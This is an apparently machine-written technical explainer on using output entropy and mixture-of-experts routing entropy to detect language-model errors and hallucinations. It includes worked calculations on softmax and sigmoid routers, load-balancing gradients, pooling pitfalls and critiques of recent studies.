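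A rise in the profile roughly means that more tokens have become plausible, and a fall means that fewer remain plausible. Ali and colleagues checked this by counting the tokens needed to cover 60 percent of the probability at each layer. Changes in this count tracked changes in entropy, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 in four models. The logit lens is an approximation, because training does not require the output matrix to be able to decode the hidden states of earlier layers. A refinement called the tuned lens therefore adds a small trained conversion at each layer.

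Ali and colleagues tested whether the profiles could help detect errors by giving one Llama and one Gemma model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. They recorded the profile for each answer and labelled the answer correct or incorrect. They then tested how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the correct answers from their profiles. This classifier gives a new profile the most common label among the profiles most similar to it.

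The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.74, depending on the model and the prompt. The Llama model produced both extremes, scoring 0.74 with a plain prompt and 0.67 with a prompt that told it to reply only with the correct option. These results are well above chance, but chance is the only baseline, so they do not show whether the earlier layers add information beyond the last layer's entropy or the probability of the chosen letter.

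Another experiment gives some reason to think that the earlier layers could help. The task was to tell from the profile whether a Gemma model was continuing a story, counting its words or summarising it. Using all the layers gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the last layer alone.

Since entropy profiles revealed the type of task so well in this experiment, they may also reveal the subject of an exam question. A classifier could then predict errors by recognising subjects in which the model does badly, without measuring the model's uncertainty about the particular question. Ali and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, so their results do not show how entropy profiles compare with routing signals.

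### Neurons that set the spread

The spread of the output distribution also depends on a small group of neurons in the last layer. Each neuron is a unit of the feed-forward part that, when active, adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state. Some neurons add large vectors that have almost no direct effect on the logits, even though training penalises large weights and should shrink any that serve no purpose. Gurnee and colleagues named these units entropy neurons, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what they do.

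Entropy neurons work through layer normalisation, a step just before the output matrix that rescales the hidden state to a standard size. Some directions in the hidden state have almost no direct effect on the logits that the output matrix produces. In GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 entries, there are about a dozen such directions, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to them. This makes the hidden state longer without changing the part that determines the logits. Normalisation then shrinks the whole vector back to the standard size, including that part, so the logits move closer together.

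Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so after normalisation the part that affects the logits is 60 percent as large as before. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens become 2.4, 1.2 and 0. The first token is still the most likely, but the probabilities change from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.72, 0.22 and 0.07, and the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.08 bits.

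Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by fixing a neuron's activity at its average value and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They then repeated the test while preventing the normalisation step from responding. This made no significant difference to the effect of fixing 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it substantially reduced the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, including Llama 2 7B, where fixing them changed the entropy but rarely the most likely token.

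These neurons appear to act as a hedge. One in GPT-2 Small makes the model slightly worse when its prediction is right, but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is clearest in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues showed the model passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row, so that the second copy was easy to predict. When they stopped the neuron from becoming more active during the second copy, the output entropy fell by up to 70 percent. Much of the remaining uncertainty therefore came from one neuron rather than from close competition between tokens.

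Token entropy thus reflects both how strongly the evidence favours one token and how much the model has learned to hedge in that kind of text. The hedging may help a detector if it follows the model's actual error rate. But two questions that the model is equally likely to answer correctly could get different entropies because one triggers more hedging.

Training a model for chat after it has learned to predict text often changes how confident it is. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether entropy neurons cause this change. They found largely the same entropy neurons before and after the training, with very similar weights, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. They compared the neurons' weights but not their activity, so it is still unclear whether the same neurons respond to different inputs after the training.

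Entropy neurons may also influence which answer a model gives. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that they inhibit copying from the prompt, and that disabling them changes how much the model relies on the prompt versus what it learned in training. Shrinking all the logits in proportion cannot change their order, so the neurons must have some other effect in these cases, perhaps a small direct one that matters when two answers are nearly tied. The finding could also apply to questions whose supplied text lacks the answer, where a model may fall back on what it has learned, but the experiments only cover text that conflicts with the model's knowledge.

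## Measuring how evenly a router spreads its weight

Routing entropy is calculated with the same formula as output entropy, applied to a router's weights, so each token gets one value per MoE layer. The calculation involves several choices, and some of them can change which of two questions looks more uncertain.

### From router scores to an entropy

The first step is to record the router's raw scores for every token in every MoE layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers with 128 experts each, so a 100-token question produces 614,400 scores. Saving all of them matters because the model may use only a few. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes the router of gpt-oss-20b, which scores 32 experts, keeps the four highest scores and applies the softmax only to those. Someone who logs only the resulting weights gets four numbers per layer and cannot recover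 the other 28 scores.

The second step is to turn the scores into weights with a softmax over all N experts. For gpt-oss-20b the researcher has to do this separately, since the model never does. Li points out that taking the softmax before or after the selection picks the same experts, because the softmax preserves the order of the scores. If the model rescales the selected weights to sum to one, the final weights are the same too. For a selected expert i with score zᵢ,

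gᵢ / Σ gⱼ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where j runs over the selected experts

The full softmax divides every weight by the same total, which cancels when the selected weights are rescaled. The unselected scores therefore don't affect the rescaled weights, although *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), which traces facts to individual experts, claims that they do.

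In such a model, the scores of the losing experts have no further effect on the layer's output, but they still count in an entropy over all N experts. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) notes that during training, the penalty for wrong predictions depends on the router only through the rescaled weights, while a separate objective that balances the load between experts also uses the full distribution. An entropy over all experts therefore depends partly on scores that the prediction task does not shape directly.

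The third step is the entropy itself:

H = −Σ gᵢ log gᵢ, where i runs over all N experts

The fourth step divides H by its maximum, log N, which puts the result between 0 and 1. *GW-MoE* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used this normalised entropy to compare models with different numbers of experts.

Normalised entropy has the same maximum for every model, but its intermediate values still depend on the number of experts. A router that divides all its weight evenly among eight experts has a normalised entropy of 0.60 if the layer has 32 experts, 0.50 if it has 64, and 0.43 if it has 128. Raising 2 to the power of the unnormalised entropy in bits can make comparisons between models clearer. This gives an effective number of experts, which is eight in all three cases.

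### All experts or only the selected ones

Some researchers may prefer to compute the entropy over the k selected experts, since only those process the token. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights over all four experts | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Normalised entropy over all four | 0.73 | 0.85 |
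| Top two weights, rescaled | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.79, 0.21 |
| Normalised entropy over the top two | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Token B looks more uncertain when all four experts count, and token A does when only the top two count. The full entropy splits into parts that show why. If m is the share of the weight that goes to the selected experts, then

H = h(m) + m · H(selected) + (1 − m) · H(unselected)

where h(m) is the entropy of the two-way split between m and 1 − m, and the other two entropies use weights rescaled to sum to one. Token A has m = 0.9, and its entropy in bits is 0.47 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.47. Token B has m = 0.7, which gives 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.71. Token B places more weight outside the selected pair, and an entropy over the top two leaves that weight out.

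The better choice depends on what "uncertain" means. Token A has two clear top experts with equal weight. Token B has one clear top expert and a three-way tie for second, so the choice of second expert is arbitrary. If "uncertain" means that the router could easily have picked other experts, token B is the uncertain one and the full entropy ranks the tokens correctly.

*Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) argues that when the entropy is high, a small change in the input or the model's parameters could change which experts are selected. But the selection can also be unstable when the entropy is low. Router weights of 0.90, 0.034, 0.033 and 0.033 have a normalised entropy of only 0.31, yet the last three are so close that a small change could alter which expert comes second, and so which two experts a top-2 router selects. The gap between the weights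 of the last expert selected and the first one rejected measures this instability more directly.

Entropy over the selected experts is also uninformative when k is 1. Switch-Base-8, one of the models that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned, sends each token to one of eight experts, so that expert's rescaled weight is always 1 and the entropy is always zero.

### Routers without a softmax

Several current open models do not use a softmax in their routers at all. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the main alternative, which applies a sigmoid to each score separately:

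σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A sigmoid gives each expert a value between 0 and 1, and the values need not sum to one. Under a softmax, one expert can gain weight only if others lose it. *Finedeep* (2025) describes this as competition between experts, which the sigmoid removes.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the sigmoid used in DeepSeek-V3 with the square root of softplus, where softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)). With either function, a researcher has to divide each expert's value by the total before computing the entropy. The table does this for a router with four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

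| Function | Models that use it | Shares of the four experts | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Qwen3-30B-A3B; gpt-oss-20b (selected experts only) | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Sigmoid | GLM-4.5-Air, DeepSeek-V3, K3 | 0.37, 0.31, 0.21, 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Square root of softplus | DeepSeek-V4 | 0.36, 0.29, 0.21, 0.14 | 0.96 |

The scores are identical in all three rows, so the differences in entropy come entirely from the function. This fits the remark in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* that the weights in GLM-4.5-Air are generally much more even than those in Qwen3. Such a difference does not show that GLM's router is less certain about its experts.

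Dividing by the total also discards information that a sigmoid router computes. The normalised entropy is 1 whether all four experts have a sigmoid value of 0.9 or all four have a value of 0.1, even though every expert responds strongly to the token in the first case and none does in the second. The second case seems more like the unfamiliar input that a detector should find.

The entropy can even make a token that suits no expert look more certain than one with higher scores. For very negative scores, the sigmoid behaves almost like an exponential, so the shares approach those of a softmax. Scores of −8, −9, −10 and −11 therefore give a normalised entropy of 0.68, compared with 0.94 for scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. For sigmoid routers, it makes sense to record the total or the highest value alongside the entropy.

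K3, which is probably the open-weight model Kimi K3, uses different values to select experts and to weight them. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), its router selects 16 of 896 experts for each token by the sum of a sigmoid value and a correction specific to each expert, but computes the weights without the correction. The selected experts are therefore not always the ones with the highest sigmoid values. Entropy calculated without the correction describes how well the experts match the token, while entropy calculated with it describes the competition for selection.

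K3 also has two shared experts, which process every token. The router does not choose them, so routing entropy does not measure their contribution to the output.

Some layers yield no useful entropy. The first few MoE layers of DeepSeek-V4 use hash routing, in which a fixed rule assigns experts to each token by its index in the vocabulary. The word "Mars" goes to the same experts in those layers whether the question is about its moons or about the first person to walk there. A study of DeepSeek-V4 should leave these layers out when averaging entropy.

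### How much tokens differ

Routing entropy varies considerably between tokens in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues measured it in the first MoE layer of three models on Alpaca, a dataset of paired instructions and responses. In Mixtral-8×7B the normalised entropy averaged 0.79, with 0.63 at the bottom 5 percent of tokens and 0.93 at the top 5 percent. The range was narrower in the other two models, from 0.81 to 0.93 in DeepSeek-16B and from 0.88 to 0.97 in JetMoE-8B.

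Mixtral's average corresponds to about five equally weighted experts out of eight, and JetMoE's average of 0.94 to about seven. High routing entropy was therefore normal for these models. An entropy of 0.93 was unusual for Mixtral but slightly below average for JetMoE, so a fixed threshold that works for one model is unlikely to work for another. Both models are from 2024, and their first layers may not resemble the rest of the network.

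Wu and colleagues called tokens in the top 5 percent of routing entropy "uncertain" and set the threshold for JetMoE at 2.0. They don't give the unit, but it must be nats, where the maximum for eight experts is 2.08. In bits the maximum would be 3, and a threshold of 2.0 would count almost every token as uncertain. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning multiplied the number of uncertain tokens in JetMoE by 3.4, so a threshold set before fine-tuning can't be reused afterward without checking it again.

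Wu and colleagues tested whether the router chose badly for these tokens by sending each uncertain token in JetMoE's last layer to two random experts, with a weight of 0.5 each. Average results on tests of science questions, school mathematics and programming improved, but results got worse when they did the same to an equal share of arbitrary tokens. They conclude that uncertain tokens may go to the wrong experts.

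The comparison with arbitrary tokens shows that entropy identified tokens for which the router's choice of experts mattered less. It is harder to explain why random experts would do better than the router's choice instead of equally well. The experiment also changed the weights, and Wu and colleagues did not test the original experts with weights of 0.5. Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns the choice of experts for one token in one layer, not whether the model's final answer is wrong.

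### Pooling over tokens and layers

A detector usually needs one score per question, so it has to combine the entropies of many tokens. If it uses only the question's tokens, it can produce a score before the model answers. Fonseca and colleagues used only the answer's tokens, which suits their aim of finding invented passages. With unanswerable questions, however, the entropy of a refusal may differ from that of an invented answer only because the two contain different words.

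In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) decided against using the question's last token, even though the network has processed the whole question by then. They explain that router weights vary more from token to token than hidden states do, because the weights depend on factors such as part of speech, token type and position. A question that ends in a question mark and one that ends in a noun might therefore differ in last-token entropy for reasons unrelated to their answers.

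Chat formats reduce this problem because they usually end every prompt with the same marker, but the result still depends on one token per layer. The mean over all tokens is more stable, though it may dilute a signal that appears only at the word making the question unanswerable. A maximum would preserve that signal, but it would also pick up any unusual token in the question.

Routing entropy also differs systematically between layers. Bandarkar and colleagues measured it in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and gpt-oss-20b, using translations of the same texts into 13 languages. In all four models, it tended to fall from the early layers to the late ones. Averaging the raw entropies of all layers therefore mixes values from different ranges, and the layers whose entropy varies most dominate the average. Fonseca and colleagues avoid this by standardising each layer's entropy separately and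 training a classifier on the values from all layers. The classifier can learn which layers are informative, but it needs labelled examples.

The same measurements suggest that an even spread does not always mean ignorance. Entropy fell much more steeply for languages other than English, especially in the last layer. OLMoE is much worse in those languages, yet its late routers concentrated their weight more on fewer experts. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that only a few experts specialise in producing other languages, while English text has a wider choice of suitable experts. In a test set with several languages, pooled entropy would partly measure the language of the question.

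### Routing entropy and expert usage entropy

To compare routing between languages, Bandarkar and colleagues first averaged the router weights over all tokens of a text. The entropy of that average is an expert usage entropy, which describes how widely the whole text draws on the experts. It is a different quantity from the average of the individual tokens' entropies.

Suppose a layer has two experts and processes two texts of two tokens each. In the first text, the router sends one token entirely to expert 1 and the other entirely to expert 2. In the second text, it splits each token's weight evenly between the experts. Each expert gets half of the total weight in both texts, so the usage entropy is 1 bit in both. But the routing entropy of each token is zero in the first text and 1 bit in the second.

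A general identity connects the two:

usage entropy = mean routing entropy + I(token; expert)

The last term, the mutual information between token and expert, measures how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about which expert will process it. In the first text, the token determines the expert completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit and the mean routing entropy is zero. In the second text, knowing the token doesn't help predict the expert, so the mutual information is zero and the mean routing entropy is 1 bit. A high usage entropy can therefore come from a router that spreads its weight across experts for every token, or from one that concentrates its weight on a single expert per token but uses different experts across varied text.

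The identity holds if usage is the average of the full weights. Many studies instead count how often the router selects each expert, and give all k selected experts equal credit. Each token then contributes an even split over k experts, whose entropy is always log k, so

usage entropy = log k + I(token; expert)

In this version, usage entropy contains no information about how evenly the router spread its weight for any token.

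*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured usage entropy for Hebrew and English text in models with 128 experts per layer, where the maximum is 7 bits. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, usage entropy was roughly 71 to 79 percent of the maximum, or 5.0 to 5.5 bits. The model runs eight experts per token, so if the study counted them equally, 3 of those bits are fixed by the design and the other 2.0 to 2.5 reflect differences between tokens. Usage entropy was higher for English than for Hebrew in most layers.

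Papers often call both quantities "routing entropy." *MoRE* (2026) reports a "routing entropy" computed from the number of tokens each expert receives over a whole training set. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses the term for an entropy of selection counts over all the tokens of a language. Both are usage entropies, which can't show whether a router was undecided about a particular token. Confusing the two quantities can reverse a conclusion. In one of the models that Fonseca and colleagues tested, usage entropy ranked hallucinated answers above sound ones with an AUROC of 0.88, while routing entropy scored 0.33.

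### Other quantities from the router

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, offers another way to describe a spread of weights. It is the sum of the squared weights:

F = Σ gᵢ²

F is 1 when one expert has all the weight and 1/N when all N experts have equal weight. Its inverse, 1/F, is another measure of the effective number of experts. For tokens A and B in the earlier example, it is 2.44 and 2.70, compared with 2.77 and 3.26 from the entropy. The values are lower because squaring reduces the influence of small weights. Fonseca and colleagues apply 1/F to expert usage rather than to the weights of a single token, and also compute the Gini impurity, 1 − F.

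For a single token and layer, the inverse index (1/F) and the Gini impurity (1 − F) always give the same ranking, since both fall as F rises. Yet in OLMoE, Fonseca and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.69 for one and 0.60 for the other on the same answers. The difference presumably comes from pooling, because averaging 1/F over many layers gives a different order from averaging 1 − F. The pooling method can matter as much as the signal.

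The similarity of expert outputs uses what the selected experts compute, in addition to their weights. If eᵢ is the output of expert i, Fonseca and colleagues define it as

S = Σ Σ gᵢ gⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), where i and j each run over the selected experts

The cosine is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Fonseca and colleagues interpret a low S as disagreement between experts, like disagreement between separately trained models answering the same question. However, an MoE layer adds the experts' outputs, so two experts may give different outputs because they supply different parts of the result.

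The formula also includes the pairs in which i and j are the same expert. Their cosine is always 1, so they contribute the sum of the squared weights. If two experts have outputs at right angles, S is 0.50 when their weights are 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.82 when their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, even though the outputs agree no better in the second case. To measure agreement alone, researchers should leave out these pairs and rescale the rest.

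The variance of the router scores measures how far a token's N raw scores lie from their average. It needs no softmax, so it works for any router that computes scores. When the scores are close together, the softmax entropy in nats is about log N minus half the variance, so a low variance corresponds to a high entropy. Li's Bayesian routers, which model a probability distribution over the routing decision, also make it possible to measure a different variance, which is how much one expert's score changes between random draws. A router could give all its experts the same score on every draw, and both variances would then be zero even though the entropy would be at its maximum.

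### The length trap

Long questions can have a different mean entropy from short ones even when the router treats their content the same way. Suppose the first ten tokens of any prompt have a normalised entropy of 0.6 and all later tokens have 0.8. The mean is 0.70 for a prompt of 20 tokens and 0.79 for one of 200. If the unanswerable questions in a dataset tend to be longer, mean entropy will seem to detect them.

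In a self-published 2026 post, Shorthill, a software developer without research training, reported that for 168 prompts, mean routing entropy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with prompt complexity, but a higher one, 0.88, with token count. Shorthill also found almost no correlation between entropy at the last token and complexity (0.02). The evidence is weak because Shorthill used heavily compressed models and applied a softmax to scores from DeepSeek's routers, which use a sigmoid. The forum's moderators also rejected the post for insufficient quality.

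Usage entropy tends to rise with text length. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts for each token, so if every selected expert gets equal credit, the usage entropy in a layer is 3 bits after one token and at most 4 bits after two. It cannot reach the maximum of 6 bits before the eighth token, and it tends to keep rising after that as rarer experts come into use.

Using only the last token removes the effect of averaging, but not every effect of length. The last token of a long prompt is at a later position, so if entropy changes with position, long and short prompts will still differ. It is safer to compare questions with the same number of tokens, or to check whether the signal still separates the classes among questions of similar length. Token count alone should also serve as a baseline, since it is trivial to compute.

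Minimal pairs reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the question about Suzanne's race, deleting the distance shortens the text by a few tokens and shifts all later tokens to earlier positions. The tokens before the deletion have the same routing entropies in both versions, because each token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so including them in a mean only dilutes the difference. The fairest comparison uses the shared tokens after the deletion, with a few neutral words added to the shorter version so that those tokens keep their positions.

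## What training teaches the router

The argument for treating routing entropy as a warning starts with training. Experts come to specialise in different areas of knowledge, and the router learns which experts suit an input. If none of them suit it, training has given the router no basis for favouring one, so it gives them all similar weights. On this argument, similar weights indicate that the model lacks the knowledge it needs.

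The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Even if missing knowledge always produced even routing weights, other causes could produce them too, and a detector would then raise many false alarms. The claims about specialisation and learning are also uncertain, and researchers have tested several of them.

### Experts cover unrelated subjects

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether each expert specialises in a subject. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical construction. The features active on a token predicted which experts gpt-oss-20b's router would select, with an average F1 score of 0.73, so routing follows patterns in the text.

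For each expert, Lasy and colleagues then took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The features of an expert with a single subject should all fall into one cluster, while 20 features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE. One expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

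Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert because they rarely appear together, so they seldom interfere with each other. They also suggest that load balancing scatters related text by pushing the router to use all experts about equally. If a training batch contains mostly legal documents, for example, the router has to spread legal tokens over all the experts. This second explanation may not apply to OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens should cover many subjects.

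The clustering test is rather strict, since a broad subject such as medicine could fill several of the 50 clusters. The averages are also below the random level, which leaves room for partial specialisation. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that every subject it examined was overrepresented in some experts. An expert can therefore lean towards a subject without being limited to it.

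Routing follows features of the text, which matters more for the argument about ignorance. The Mars question has the familiar form of a trivia question, so a router that follows such features could send it to well-matched experts even though no answer exists. The same could happen with a question about an obscure fact in a familiar subject.

Routing also depends on different things at different depths. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into code. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, largely the same experts processed the word in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Routing entropy in early layers may therefore reflect individual words more than the question they form.

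### Gradients reach only the selected experts

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The gradient of the loss with respect to a number in the network is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Training moves each parameter in the direction opposite to its gradient.

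Yoon and colleagues derive the gradient for a router's scores. Let y be the layer's output, the sum of gᵢ Eᵢ(h) over the selected experts, with the weights gᵢ rescaled to sum to one. If the score zⱼ of a selected expert rises slightly, its weight rises in proportion to gⱼ(1 − gⱼ), and the weight of every other selected expert falls in proportion to gᵢgⱼ. Together, these changes move y by gⱼ(Eⱼ(h) − y) per unit of score. The effect on the loss L is

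∂L/∂zⱼ = gⱼ ∇L · (Eⱼ(h) − y) if expert j is selected, and 0 otherwise

where ∇L describes how the loss responds to changes in y. The second case is zero because the score of an unselected expert appears nowhere in y.

The router from earlier, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, runs two of its four experts with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. In this simplified example, each expert outputs a single number, and the loss falls by 1 for every unit by which y rises. If expert 1 outputs 1 and expert 2 outputs 3, then y is 1.54. The gradient of the loss is 0.39 for the first score and −0.39 for the second, so training lowers the first and raises the second. Expert 4 might have output 10 and reduced the loss far more, but it did not run, so training on this token does not raise its score.

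Some models do not rescale the selected weights, so the unselected experts' scores affect y through the softmax denominator. The gradient for an unselected expert's score is −gⱼ ∇L · y. This still doesn't contain Eⱼ(h), so it can't reflect whether that expert would have helped.

The router can learn about an unselected expert only indirectly. Each expert's score is the product of the hidden state and that expert's weight vector, which training adjusts on the tokens the expert processes. For all other tokens, the score is an extrapolation. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) finds that the router's vectors come to match the structure of the experts, which gives some reason to think the extrapolation is useful.

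However, a model may not need a learned router. *Self-Routing* (2026) removed the router's parameters and used selected entries of the hidden state as expert scores. The resulting model matched one with a learned router on downstream tests. The rest of the network had apparently learned to put information useful for routing in those entries. The experiment used only eight experts per layer, so the result may not hold for models with over a hundred.

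### Load balancing flattens the weights of popular experts

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The others then receive too little training to become useful, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains. Developers usually prevent this with an extra loss, of which the most common form is

R = λN Σ fᵢ p̄ᵢ, where i runs over all N experts

Here fᵢ is expert i's share of the selections in a batch, p̄ᵢ is its average weight under a softmax over all experts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Selection involves a hard cut-off, so training treats fᵢ as fixed and changes only the weights. For a batch of T tokens, the gradient for expert i's score on a token with weights p₁ to p_N is

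∂R/∂zᵢ = (λN/T) pᵢ (fᵢ − Σ pⱼ fⱼ)

The load-balancing formula doesn't include expert outputs or prediction loss. It lowers the scores of experts that receive a large share of the batch's tokens and raises the scores of the others, regardless of which experts would be best for each token.

The loss depends on averages over a batch, so it rewards high usage entropy, not high routing entropy for each token. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Routing for Principled Alignment with MoE Dynamics*, state that the loss implicitly maximises routing entropy, but this is true only of the entropy of average usage.

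The loss can still change the entropy of individual tokens while usage is uneven. Suppose the four experts receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the selections, and a token gives them weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Leaving out the common factor λN/T, the gradients for their scores are 0.033, −0.012, −0.013 and −0.007. Training lowers the score of expert 1 and raises the other three, so the token's entropy rises. If the weights were reversed, with 0.64 on the rarely used expert 4, training would raise that expert's score and the entropy would fall. Two tokens with equally good matches can therefore end up with different entropies because one matches a popular expert.

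The strength of the penalty also matters. Chen and colleagues trained small models with different values of λ and found that 0.01 kept the router's scores small, while 0.0001 let them grow quickly. Smaller scores lie closer together and give more even weights, so the general level of routing entropy depends partly on a training setting unrelated to any question. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* found that the standard balancing loss also made the router's vectors nearly three times more similar. Its comparison model used a different balancing method and lacked a second penalty on large scores, so the balancing loss may not account for the whole difference.

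The other method adds a separate correction to each expert's score before selection, raising it for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones. No balancing gradient reaches the router. Like the loss, the correction depends only on how often the router selects each expert.

None of these objectives directly links a token's entropy to the model's error on that token. Nahshan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) added such a link during fine-tuning in *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. One of their methods pushes a token's selected weights to be more concentrated, as measured by the sum of their squares, when the token's loss is larger. Difficult tokens should therefore end up with less even weights, which is the opposite of what the argument about ignorance assumes. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests rose by 2.1 percentage points for a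 Granite model and fell by 0.4 for OLMoE. The Granite gain is uncertain because the baseline's accuracy on one test varied widely between runs. Still, neither model needed even weights on difficult tokens to perform about as well as before.

### Hard tokens and better routes

Yoon and colleagues tested directly whether routers choose good experts. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve hard competition problems and kept solutions with correct answers. For each token of a solution, they compared the eight experts the router had selected in the last MoE layer with 32 alternative sets of eight. They made each alternative by adding random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts and taking the new top eight. Every set, or route, needed the same amount of computation. They ran the rest of the model with each route and recorded the probability of the solution's next token.

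Tokens whose average probability under the alternative routes is above 0.9 count as confident, those at 0.5 or below as fragile, and those in between as ambiguous.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard route was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability of the next token, standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability of the next token, best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

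On confident tokens, the choice of route hardly mattered. On fragile tokens, the best route raised the probability of the right token by 20.4 percentage points, so the model contained experts that could have helped but did not run. The pattern also appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, with gains of 11.8 to 24.9 points on fragile tokens.

The 0.8 percent figure makes the router look worse than it is. If all 33 routes were equally good, the standard route would be the best about 3 percent of the time, so 0.8 percent is worse than chance. One likely reason is that the alternatives are random variations on the standard route, so it falls near the middle of their range and is rarely the best or the worst. It was among the ten best on 36.7 percent of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30.3 percent expected by chance. The best route also has an advantage because Yoon and colleagues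 chose it after seeing which of the 33 gave the right token the highest probability.

Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B to favour routes with a lower loss. This router holds less than 0.001 percent of the parameters, yet both models then solved slightly more competition problems when allowed several attempts. At least some errors on hard tokens therefore seem to come from the choice of experts rather than missing knowledge.

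These results are about which experts the router chose. Yoon and colleagues did not report whether routing entropy, which measures how evenly the router spreads its weight, was higher on fragile tokens. A router could put almost all its weight on a poorly chosen expert, and entropy would be low despite the mistake. It could also choose badly because many experts had nearly equal scores. If that happened regularly, high entropy would be a useful sign of difficulty, but it would indicate a poor choice among capable experts as often as a lack of knowledge.

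### Experts that hold rare facts

Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Awakening Dormant Experts* that routers learn to favour experts that handle ordinary language, because common patterns dominate training. As a result, they say, experts that hold rare facts get low scores even when the model needs them. If a router put most of its weight on a few generalist experts, its entropy would be low even while the model invented an answer.

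To find the neglected experts, Hu and colleagues ran models on ordinary web text and selected high-loss tokens. They removed one expert at a time, divided its weight among the others and measured how much the loss rose. They defined an expert's impact as the average rise over the high-loss tokens for which the router had selected it. In layer 22 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, many experts had a high impact but very low router weights.

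This finding is consistent with a router that works properly. A specialized expert that is rarely needed should have a low weight on most tokens and a large effect on the few it processes. Hu and colleagues measured impact only on tokens where the router had already selected the expert, so their measurements do not show that the router failed to select it for other tokens where it would have helped.

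They also changed the routing and tested whether the answers improved. Their method adds a bonus for high-impact experts to the router's weights and runs more experts in the layers that matter most for hard tokens, while keeping the total number constant. Scores on three sets of factual tests rose by an average of 3.1 percentage points across three models. On TriviaQA, which asks for specific facts, scores changed by +1.2 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, −0.4 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and +3.7 for GPT-OSS-20B. Most of DeepSeek's overall gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the evidence for the claim about rare facts is mixed.

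Hu and colleagues assume that routers are uncertain on hard factual tokens, but they did not measure routing entropy. They state that the bonus is small enough to matter only when the router is uncertain. However, the bonus can be as large as 0.1, while an even split among Qwen's 128 experts would give each a weight of about 0.008. The bonus could therefore overrule a router with a clear preference, so the improvement does not show whether the original weights were even or concentrated.

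### Unfamiliar text and interchangeable experts

Strange inputs could plausibly produce even weights. Each score depends on how well the hidden state lines up with one expert's vector. A hidden state that lies mostly in other directions scores close to zero for every expert, so the weights are nearly equal. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web texts, the router's largest weight tended to fall, as did the alignment between the hidden states and the router.

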